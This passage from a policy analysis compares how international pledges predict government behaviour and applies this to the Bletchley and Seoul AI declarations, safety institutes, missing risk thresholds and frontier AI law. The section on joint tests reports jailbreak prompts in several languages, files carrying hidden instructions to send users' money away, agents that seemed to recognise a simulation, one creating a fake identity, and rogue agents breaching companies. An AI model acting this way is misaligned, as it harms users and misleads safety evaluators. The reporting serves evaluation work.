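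According to *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, 81% of states, and 78% of democracies, violated the torture convention in the year they ratified it.

Simmons (2009) is more hopeful, concluding in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that ratifying human rights treaties improves governments' practice on average. She argues that enforcement comes from inside the country, because a ratified treaty can put an issue on the government's agenda, give judges a text to apply and give people a reason to organise. She finds the benefits mainly in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where institutions are still changing. People in stable democracies already have most of these rights and so have less reason to mobilise, while people in stable autocracies have little chance of success.

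The book combines statistics on many different rights with case studies from Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia, so it has no single number to compare with the other studies. Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, calls the combined evidence "pretty compelling" and accepts that no one indicator or estimate settles the matter. The same article describes a survey experiment with well-informed opinion leaders in the United States and Colombia. Everyone answered a question about limiting psychological abuse of detainees, but only half read a sentence saying that their country had ratified a treaty against it. The answers suggest that people who know about a legal commitment hold their government to it. This gives some support to the theory of audience costs, though answering a survey commits a person to much less than voting does, and most voters aren't reminded of the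 treaty.

If Simmons is right, a signature can matter long after the government that signed has left power. Augusto Pinochet's government ratified the torture convention, and later governments used it to hold him to account, which nobody could have predicted from his beliefs when Chile ratified it.

### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

In monetary policy, signing is a much better predictor. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can choose to accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which forbids restrictions on payments for current transactions such as imports and interest. Acceptance is permanent, and breaches are easy to see because the IMF publishes each country's restrictions every year.

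In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) examined 133 countries over an average of about twenty years each. Controlling for economic conditions, she found that a country had an 87% chance of restricting payments if it had not accepted the IMF's Article VIII, and a 69% chance if it had. This 18-point gap widened to about 27 points two years after a country last had restrictions and practically disappeared by the sixth year. Simmons concluded that governments complied to protect their reputation with investors and traders.

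von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and objected that the IMF usually urges a country to sign only after it has removed most of its restrictions. In the raw data, signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed and non-signatories in 76%. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before they did so. In those last years before signing they were statistically indistinguishable from countries that had signed.

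Simply comparing signatories with non-signatories can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 50 governments believe in open markets and restrict payments 20% of the time, while another 50 don't and restrict payments 80% of the time. If 40 of the believers and 10 of the others sign the treaty, and signing changes no government's behavior, signatories will still restrict payments 32% of the time and non-signatories 68%, a 36-point gap that the treaty did not cause.

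Controlling for measurable differences such as growth or trade helps, but nobody can directly measure a government's belief in open markets. von Stein therefore tried to estimate its influence indirectly:

1. One equation predicts which countries sign. Some sign even though their measurable traits make signing look unlikely, so something unmeasured must be pushing them towards it.
2. Two more equations predict restrictions, one for signatories and one for non-signatories. These also leave some behaviour unexplained.
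3. The model estimates whether the unexplained parts go together. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, which means that whatever unmeasured quality made a country likelier to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. For non-signatories it was −0.34, which was not statistically significant.
4. With that correlation taken into account, the model predicts how the average non-signatory would behave, first as a non-signatory and then as if it had signed. The difference is the estimated effect of signing.

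That effect was 13 percentage points in a country's first year without restrictions. From the second year on, it was close to zero, compared with 23 points in the uncorrected model. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries, allowing markets to identify governments that were already willing and able to keep their payments open.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may improve its policy before signing because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the early improvement. Von Stein had anticipated this argument, noting that countries imposed restrictions more often after the year of signing than during it, which is surprising if governments were trying to build a reputation.

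Their statistical objections are more damaging. Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model with the correlations fixed at zero, which removes only the correction for selection. The estimated effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points in the first year and from 12.9 to 16.4 in the second. Most of the difference between the two studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each handled the time since a country last had restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that one variable in the signing equation predicted signing so perfectly that the estimates were unreliable.

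They then tried matching each signatory with a country that had not signed but had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. They also matched countries on other characteristics, including membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital, which they used as signs of political will. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

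That interval is very wide, and matching can't remove unmeasured differences. On balance, the reply seems to show that von Stein's correction was too fragile to support the conclusion that signing hardly matters, but it doesn't establish how much signing does matter. The dispute is less important for a forecaster, because both sides agree that signatories were less likely to impose restrictions. The signature was informative largely because the IMF held countries back until they had changed their policies. Britain was much less selective in its invitations to Bletchley, since a country only had to have thought about the subject.

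A change of government can also weaken the commitment. The political scientist T. Camber Warren and co-authors found that a country's likelihood of complying with Article VIII changed when its executive shifted to the left or the right.

### Leaders' pledges at the G7 and G20

The communiqués of the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies whose leaders meet every year, are closer to Bletchley in form because they are not binding. Research groups based at the University of Toronto score how well members keep their commitments. A recent summit may produce several hundred commitments, and the researchers select perhaps twenty to score. For each one, a member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised.

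The researchers convert the average score into a percentage. Over the long run, the results are about 75% for the G7 and a little over 70% for the G20, with higher scores at several recent G7 summits. Partial compliance scores 0, which converts to 50%, so these percentages are not the share of promises kept. A group in which every member did only part of what it promised would get 50%, and one in which half the members complied fully and half partially would get 75%.

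Easy promises raise the scores further. If leaders promise to "support" research on safe AI, a member can earn full marks for a grant programme it would have funded anyway. The scoring also doesn't compare members with similar countries that made no promise, so it is open to the objection that Downs and colleagues raised about treaty compliance.

The results look different when a pledge is specific enough to break. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders pledged to raise no new trade barriers for twelve months. By March 2009, the World Bank had found that 17 of the group's members had introduced measures that restricted trade. Many of the measures were small, and the pledge may have prevented worse ones, but a forecaster who expected members to keep it would have been wrong about most of them within four months.

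### The Nuclear Security Summits

Pledges that governments wrote for themselves did better. In 2010, the United States started a series of four summits to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. The 47 countries at the first meeting in Washington endorsed a non-binding communiqué with the goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Many also brought specific pledges of their own, which officials called "house gifts", such as giving up a stock of highly enriched uranium or converting a research reactor to safer fuel.

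The Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two Washington organisations, counted 67 national pledges from 30 countries at the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit and judged in 2012 that governments had completed about 80% of them. Ukraine shipped out the last of its highly enriched uranium shortly before the second summit. That summit gave leaders a deadline and an audience of their peers, and outsiders could check whether the uranium had been removed.

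Even so, the 80% figure is weak evidence that the summits caused the action. Governments chose their own pledges and had good reason to choose things they expected to finish. Chile had already sent away its highly enriched uranium in March 2010, a month before the first summit. The United States often paid for the removals and had been negotiating some of them for years. The pledges were therefore a good guide to what would happen next, largely because they described actions that governments had already planned.

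At the 2014 summit, 35 of the 53 countries present signed an optional statement promising to build international nuclear security guidelines into their national rules. Russia, China, India and Pakistan initially stayed out. Because every country had endorsed the general communiqué, only the optional statement showed which governments would accept outside standards. Russia then skipped the last summit, in 2016. Weeks after that summit, a binding amendment on protecting nuclear material came into force, eleven years after states had adopted it. The summits had pressed governments to ratify it. This is probably the best evidence that repeated non-binding pledges can help bring a binding agreement into force, although the amendment was written before the summits began.

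### From Vienna to Montreal

People who hope that Bletchley will lead to a treaty can point to the ozone agreements. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which was legally binding but vague. It committed them to research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", but set no limit on any chemical. In September 1987 they agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century.

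Both the countries that wanted a stronger agreement and those that wanted a weaker one signed the Vienna Convention in 1985. The United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland had argued for restrictions on CFCs in spray cans, which several of them had already adopted at home. The European Community, whose producers had spare capacity, preferred a cap on capacity that would have constrained them very little. Japan did not sign the convention in 1985 but did sign the Montreal Protocol. A country's domestic rules and negotiating position were better evidence of what it wanted than whether it had signed.

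Several things changed in the thirty months between the two agreements:

- In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused it when the protocol was signed, but the discovery alarmed the public.
- American environmental lawyers had sued their government to force a decision on domestic CFC rules. American producers therefore faced the prospect of limits at home that foreign competitors would escape, and in 1986 the industry came out in favour of international limits.
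- Chemical companies came to believe that they could make substitutes if regulation created a market for them.
- Negotiators added restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside the protocol, which made it costly to refuse.

Governments adopted a resolution alongside the Vienna Convention that called for further talks on a protocol, so negotiators already had a schedule when scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. But a government's willingness to accept limits in 1987 depended far more on the science, the industry and the terms on offer than on what it had signed in 1985.

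### What to expect of an AI declaration

On this evidence, a forecaster should expect to learn little from a Bletchley signature beyond what they could learn from the government's existing policies. If signatories do more than other countries, much of the difference should have been visible before November 2023. Specific promises that some governments make and others decline should predict domestic policy better. Even the Seoul Ministerial Statement only partly fits that description, because its tasks are more specific than Bletchley's but nearly every government at the meeting adopted it.

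If signing itself affects domestic policy, the effect should appear where people in the country can use the text to press their government. The Bletchley Declaration contains no rule for a judge to apply, but campaigners and opposition politicians can still press ministers by quoting its sentence about catastrophic harm. This is most likely to matter in a country that has active groups working on AI risk and has not yet settled its policy. A change of government is often likely to affect policy more than the signature does.

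These comparisons have serious limits. Hathaway could compare 166 countries over four decades, but companies in two countries, the United States and China, build nearly all of the most capable AI models. Two countries are too few for any statistical method to show much, and their policies matter more than the average across all 28 signatories. Most of the other signatories have no frontier developers, so they would give up little by adopting strict rules for such companies.

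AI also changes much faster than anything in these studies. A restriction on foreign payments meant much the same thing in 1997 as in 1967, while the models that worried ministers at Bletchley were obsolete within a year or two. In the ozone case, researchers can examine what followed one discovery, whereas with AI there is a new reason to act, or to race ahead, every few months.

A government that stops torturing prisoners gives its rivals no advantage, and no country expected to gain strategic power by making CFCs. A government that restrains AI could lose much more, so the record of other pledges probably overstates how likely governments are to hold back their own AI companies.

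## Specific promises: safety institutes, joint testing and risk thresholds

Two of the promises from the Seoul summit are specific enough to check. The leaders supported a network of safety institutes, and most of their governments now have an institute. The ministers planned to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but they have never published a joint set.

### Which governments built an institute

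*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions that had a safety institute or something similar in October 2024. It describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with a common design. All three are technical bodies inside government that focus on the safety of advanced AI, and none has regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluation, which means testing what a model can do in areas such as hacking and biological weapons.

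South Korea, Kenya and Australia have since brought the number to ten, and these ten make up the international network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the network's three joint tests, based on the reports on those tests. The last column of the table gives the number of tests in which each member ran models itself, as far as the reports show. Araujo and colleagues collected the funding figures in 2024.

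| Member | Start | Funding reported in 2024 | Joint tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Taskforce in April 2023, institute in November 2023 | £100 million until 2030 | 3 |
| United States | Announced in November 2023 | $10 million for 2024/25 | 1 |
| Japan | February 2024 | Unclear | 1 |
| European Union (AI Office) | Early 2024 | €46.5 million to set it up | 1 |
| Singapore | Existing research centre took on the role in May 2024 | $37 million in 2022, later funding unclear | 3 |
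| Canada | Money promised in April 2024, launch in November 2024 | C$50 million | 0 |
| South Korea | November 2024 | No figure | 1 |
| France | Evaluation centre in 2024, national institute in early 2025 | Unclear | 1 |
| Kenya | Active by February 2025 | No figure | 0 |
| Australia | Announced in November 2025 | No figure | 2 |

The budgets cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough idea of scale. The gap between the first two institutes is clearer from their staffing. In 2024 the British one had dozens of researchers and the American one had about a dozen people.

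Only the EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers. It regulates AI across the European market, and its AI safety unit does much the same work as an institute. The other nine need companies' consent to see a model before its release. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts worry such close relations with industry could make the institutes less impartial. On the scale for follow-through, these nine bodies represent steps 1 and 2.

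Australian researchers ran models in two joint tests before their government had announced an institute, while Canada, which had promised C$50 million, has no recorded model runs. Adan and colleagues caution that the documents can't show whether this was Canada's choice. Even so, a government's decision to found an institute is an imperfect guide to whether it can test models.

Nineteen of the original Bletchley signatories are outside the network. Five of them (Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) belong to the EU, so the AI Office represents them. India announced its own institute in January 2025 but has not joined.

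China's equivalent is harder to classify. Araujo and colleagues found that the Chinese AI Safety Network had little government involvement and no website in Chinese. In February 2025, at an event around the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it as the counterpart to other countries' institutes. It seems to exist more to represent China abroad than to test Chinese models. The other twelve signatories, from Brazil to the United Arab Emirates, do not belong to the international network of institutes, and few of them have companies that build near-frontier models.

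### How well the Seoul Declaration predicted institutes

At first sight, signing the Seoul Declaration predicted membership in the network very well. Nine of the eleven signatories are members, all but Germany and Italy. Of the eighteen Bletchley signatories that did not sign the Seoul Declaration, only Kenya is a member.

But most of the nine had acted before they signed on 21 May 2024. Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU already had their bodies, Canada had promised funding, and Singapore gave its existing centre the role that same month. The declaration could therefore have helped a forecaster only with the other five signatories. Of these, France, South Korea and Australia founded national institutes within about eighteen months, and Germany and Italy did not. Among the eighteen other Bletchley signatories, Kenya and India each founded one.

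Three out of five is still a higher share than two out of eighteen, but the comparison involves very few countries, and the five are richer than most of the eighteen. As at Bletchley, one could have made much the same prediction just by knowing which countries were invited.

### Whether the summits caused the institutes

Signing the Bletchley Declaration cannot explain why Britain created its AI Safety Institute, because the institute grew out of an earlier taskforce. The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute the same week, too soon for the declaration to have influenced the decision. The EU had been designing an AI regulator since 2021, and Singapore's centre dates from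 2022.

Japan is a more plausible case of influence. Araujo and colleagues write that all three first-wave institutes were "heavily influenced" by the British process that led up to Bletchley. This is an informed but untested judgement, because they didn't set out to explain why the institutes emerged. Japan had also led the G7's work on advanced AI in 2023, which gave its government its own reason to want a technical body. A UK government press release from the Seoul summit describes the other institutions as similar to the one Britain had launched at Bletchley. Several of them are, but Britain had an obvious interest in claiming credit.

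South Korea's safety institute has the clearest link to a summit. President Yoon Suk Yeol told the other leaders at the Seoul summit that his country would work towards founding one, and when the institute opened in November, the government traced its origin to that meeting. But Yoon was hosting the summit, and hosts have more reason than other leaders to prepare an announcement.

In Australia, the text of the declaration seems to have mattered. The government signed it at Seoul in May 2024. For the next year and a half it took no visible steps to create an institute, and campaigners repeatedly pointed out that it had signed. They read more into the declaration than it contains, since the leaders had only supported "existing and ongoing" efforts, but this is the kind of domestic pressure that Simmons describes for human rights treaties. It is unknown how much the pressure contributed to the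 announcement in November 2025. The Australian case is still better evidence of a commitment effect than anything in the histories of the other nine.

For the rest, the summits seem to have mattered mainly as meetings. Britain had a working model that other governments could copy, and Araujo and colleagues note that both summits were occasions to announce news about institutes. Britain could have had the same effect with a different declaration, or perhaps without one.

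### What the network's joint tests found

In November 2024, six months after the leaders planned the network, the United States hosted its founding meeting in San Francisco. The members published three joint tests over the next eight months.

The first joint test was a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes. They ran Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, on three standard sets of questions. The American team tested it in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

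Singapore led the main part of the second test, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. The members wanted to know whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the procedure:

1. The institutes took 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They translated them into nine more languages and had native speakers check the results.
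2. Singapore put the prompts to two freely available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.
3. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable.
4. Human annotators judged the answers too, and their verdict counted when the two disagreed.

Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15%. They were weakest against attempts to trick the model. In several languages, the models began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. The judging model was reasonably good but uneven. Adan and colleagues report that it disagreed with humans in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% in Japanese. Most of the results come from a single run with few annotators, so small differences between languages mean little.

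The third test, published in July 2025, covered agents, models that can use tools to carry out a task on their own. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger.

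One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These low pass rates reflect incompetence as well as dangerous behavior, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in an execution failure.

Two models used as automated judges of the agents' behaviour disagreed with humans in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually too lenient. In one task the user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as benign. Some agents seemed to realise that the test was a simulation. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while advising that such simulations should be used responsibly. Evaluators who rely on automated judges, or assume that agents believe a test is real, could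 easily reach the wrong conclusion about a model's safety.

The tests have two weaknesses as evidence of follow-through. The first two tests used models that anyone can download, so they don't show whether developers give the institutes special access. The tests also mostly covered subjects other than the risks that ministers had called severe at Seoul, which were chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human control. Only the work on cyberattacks comes close to a danger the governments had singled out, since the Bletchley Declaration names cybersecurity. The institutes may well do more in private. Canada's institute has argued, in a paper for the network, that evaluators should withhold test data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards because publishing it could enable misuse.

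Members also shared the work unevenly. Singapore and Britain helped lead all three tests and ran models in each. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, but Singapore ran them and graded them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues argue that a country in this position takes part in evaluation without gaining the ability to do it independently. If they are right, counting the network's members overstates how many governments have reached even the first step of the scale.

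### Whether the work survived the change of names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which MLex reported under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The new names matter less than whether the tasks changed too.

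Britain's institute hardly changed its work on catastrophic risk when it was renamed. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but neither subject has much to do with catastrophic risk. Since then, the institute has led the cyber part of the third joint test and designed its statistical framework. It still studies misuse by criminals and terrorists and the loss of human control over AI.

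The American change went further. CAISI is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instructed CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. The priorities the government announced in June 2025 included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. So CAISI kept its testing role, but the government stopped emphasising loss of control, one of the two severe risks that American representatives had acknowledged at Seoul.

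The United States also took no part in the third joint test, published the month after the renaming. But it stayed in the network and hosted the December meeting in San Diego. NIST says the United States stayed because CAISI wants evaluation practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST does not mention Bletchley or Seoul in this explanation. The Trump administration kept much of the policy, but for its own reasons, so its choice is little evidence that summit commitments have a lasting effect.

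American testing has grown again since then. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Rogue AI agents had breached several companies weeks earlier, and those breaches are a more likely explanation for the framework than anything the previous administration signed.

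The network changed the most. At Seoul, leaders had suggested that it share information about risks and monitor incidents, but since July 2025 it has concentrated on how to run sound evaluations. Adan and colleagues looked for further joint tests up to October 2026 and found none. Britain became the network's coordinator in the December reorganisation. In the UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British minister and the institute's interim director talk about trust and rigorous testing, but neither mentions safety.

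The members published a list of agreed practices in February 2026 and finished their first full guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. The guide is meant for independent evaluators, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how to choose a benchmark, how to make evaluations comparable, how to draw out a model's full capabilities, and what records to keep. The members plan to cover agents next.

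This work is useful because governments can't rely on each other's evaluations until they agree on how to do them, and the second and third tests had shown how easily a poor method produces a misleading result. But a guide to measurement doesn't require any member to measure the dangers or act on the results. The narrower purpose probably also helped keep the United States as a member.

### The missing thresholds

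A threshold, in this context, is a point fixed in advance beyond which a model needs further safeguards. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish several kinds:

- A compute threshold depends on how much computation went into training the model.
- A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, together with the safeguards around it. A government might say, for instance, that nobody may release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent unless certain protections are in place.
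- A red line marks an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
- A risk threshold depends on the probability and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) does not specify which kind of threshold the ministers had in mind. They said they wanted thresholds in order to turn their shared understanding into "empirically grounded, proactive measures". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, was firmer in the UK government announcement: "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe."

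Between August and October 2024, researchers from two British research centres and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed experts on 98 statements about thresholds. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. Most participants agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that training compute should never be the only test of whether a risk is acceptable. They disagreed about what role compute should play, how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels there should be. Apart from disclosure, they did not agree on what a company should do after crossing a threshold. The researchers never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and some participants doubted it.

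The researchers presented preliminary results to an OECD (2025) expert group in November 2024, so governments had them three months before the Paris summit. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* urged governments to adopt interim thresholds and improve them later.

The ministers did not publish a joint proposal. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit's main sessions, the British institute and the OECD held a panel with people from AI companies, the EU's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries. The announcement, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, describes an international conversation about whether thresholds "could be a useful way" to express a shared understanding of risk, although ministers had planned nine months earlier to identify them. A later account of the panel, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, says the discussions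 in Paris "started this urgent process" and lists, among the open questions, what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

The summit's final statement also contains no thresholds. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) begins with the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* concludes that Paris ignored the Seoul promises "entirely". That is a slight exaggeration, given the panel, but the article is right about the result.

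Some thresholds exist, but the Seoul signatories did not set them jointly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have each set their own, and these tend to cover similar dangers, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold, but legislators agreed on it in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, and it does not define when a risk becomes severe.

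### Why one promise did better than the other

The ministers' simplest excuse is that the problem is hard. Frontier models are new and can do many things, so there are few past accidents from which to estimate a probability. Some participants in the Paris panel made this point, and others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The difficulty explains why the ministers had no good thresholds by February 2025, but it is a less convincing reason for having no proposals, because several companies had published some under the same uncertainty.

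*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government which waits for strong evidence before acting may never get it, because companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share it. The paper proposes starting with rules that produce information. It lists 15 aims for such rules and finds that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more to meet them. All seven had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

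What governments had to give up probably explains more than how hard the task was. A government can found an institute by itself for a few million dollars, and it gains expertise and a seat in the network whatever other countries do. To set a shared threshold, it has to agree with other governments, possibly including ones whose companies compete with its own, and the agreement would create an expectation that it will act when a model exceeds the threshold. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the first promise was shallow and the second was deeper. It also mattered that the ministers named no body to write the proposals for the second promise, and that the deadline fell at a summit whose French hosts had other priorities.

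Any treaty that limited dangerous models would need to define "dangerous", and the ministers' plan was a first attempt at a definition. Their failure is weak evidence against governments' willingness to agree to a treaty, since governments that wanted one would have run into the same scientific problems. After Seoul, a forecaster could reasonably have expected institutes, but the same ministers' promise of thresholds, even with a deadline, would have been a poor reason to expect thresholds.

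## Binding law on frontier models: signatories and non-signatories compared

By December 2026, seven of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration had a law in force that imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models. Six have one because they belong to the EU, whose law also applies in the 21 member countries that did not sign. The seventh is South Korea.

No signatory had promised a binding law on frontier models, but passing one is stronger evidence of a government's conviction than founding a safety institute, because companies may resist the law or threaten to keep their models out of the country.

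### Where each signatory stands

The table sorts signatories into four groups:

- In force: developers of the most capable models have binding duties under national or EU law.
- Proposed: the government has announced such duties, or a bill containing them is before the national legislature.
- Dropped: the government formally put such duties forward, then let them lapse and has not replaced them.
- Absent: none of these applies.

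American state laws don't count. The last column includes earlier steps to show reversals. For countries without a frontier law, it lists a leading national AI policy.

| Signatory | Frontier law | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force | Proposed April 2021; duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | In force | Through the EU's AI Act |
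| South Korea | In force | Passed December 2024; in force January 2026, with a grace period on most fines |
| Australia | Proposed | Guardrails proposed September 2024, dropped December 2025; new duties announced November 2026 |
| Brazil | Proposed | Senate passed a bill in December 2024 |
| United States | Proposed | Bills in Congress, none passed |
| Canada | Dropped | Bill introduced June 2022, lapsed January 2025 |
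| United Kingdom | Absent | Ministers promised legislation in July 2024 |
| China | Absent | Binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, mainly about content |
| Japan | Absent | Promotion law, May 2025 |
| India | Absent | Voluntary guidelines, November 2025 |
| Singapore | Absent | Voluntary framework for generative AI, May 2024 |
| Israel | Absent | Policy for sector regulators, December 2023 |
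| Switzerland | Absent | Decision to join the Council of Europe's AI convention, February 2025 |
| Chile | Absent | Bill on risky uses of AI, May 2024 |
| Indonesia | Absent | Ethics circular, December 2023 |
| Philippines | Absent | National roadmap, updated July 2024 |
| Kenya | Absent | National strategy, March 2025 |
| Nigeria | Absent | Draft national strategy, August 2024 |
| Rwanda | Absent | National AI policy, April 2023 |
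| Saudi Arabia | Absent | Draft law on data centres for foreign users, April 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Absent | AI charter, 2024 |
| Türkiye | Absent | National strategy, August 2021 |
| Ukraine | Absent | White paper on regulation, June 2024 |

Of the 28 countries, seven have a law on frontier models in force, three have a proposal, one has dropped its proposal, and the other 17 have neither a law nor a proposal. New Zealand, which joined later and is not counted in the 28, also has neither.

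Some of these codes are open to dispute. South Korea could fall out of the top group under a strict reading, since its government is hardly enforcing the law yet, and China could enter the group under a generous one, since its regulators already check many models before release. It is also hard to confirm that a country has no law, because a small country could have passed one that few outsiders noticed. The codes do fit a survey by a Korean journalist, 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, which covers duties on frontier models in the EU, some American states and South Korea, along with Australia's plans, and mentions no others.

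Signatories appear more likely than other countries to have binding law on frontier models, but not once EU members are separated out. Of the 193 UN members, 165 did not sign at Bletchley.

| Countries with a frontier law in force | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| EU members | 6 of 6 | 21 of 21 |
| Other UN members | 1 of 22 | 0 of 144 |
| All | 7 of 28 (25%) | 21 of 165 (13%) |

The share of governments with binding law on frontier models is about 12 percentage points higher among signatories than among non-signatories. Nearly nine of those points exist only because EU members made up a larger share of the countries Britain invited to the summit than of those it didn't. South Korea accounts for the rest.

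### The EU: one law for signatories and non-signatories

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before Bletchley. The proposal dealt with particular uses of AI and had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. Member governments and the European Parliament added rules for such models to their negotiating positions in 2022 and 2023. By October 2023, negotiators were discussing heavier duties for the most powerful models.

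Within weeks of signing the declaration, France, Germany and Italy tried to soften those duties. According to *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit*, a November 2023 briefing by the law firm Cooley, the three governments reportedly issued a joint paper that favoured "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Spain, which had also signed the declaration, wanted stricter rules, as did some other countries.

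The three governments' signatures therefore did not predict their positions in the AI Act negotiations. Commercial interests probably explain those positions better, since France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with the American laboratories. The three governments lost most of the argument. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December 2023, and the member governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration.

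The EU AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties. They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the facilities that run it from attack.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. A company that doesn't follow the code must show the regulator that it meets them another way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which compares Chinese, European and American rules, lists the four dangers the code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Three of these closely match the dangers that governments named at Bletchley and Seoul. Before putting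 a model on the market, a company must write a safety framework with risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. It must also estimate when its models might reach that tier. If an incident causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the company must report it within two days.

### What the EU can enforce

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, access and evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out these powers article by article. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

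The Commission can also take a model off the European market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That puts the EU on step 4 of the follow-through scale, which is the legal power to stop a model.

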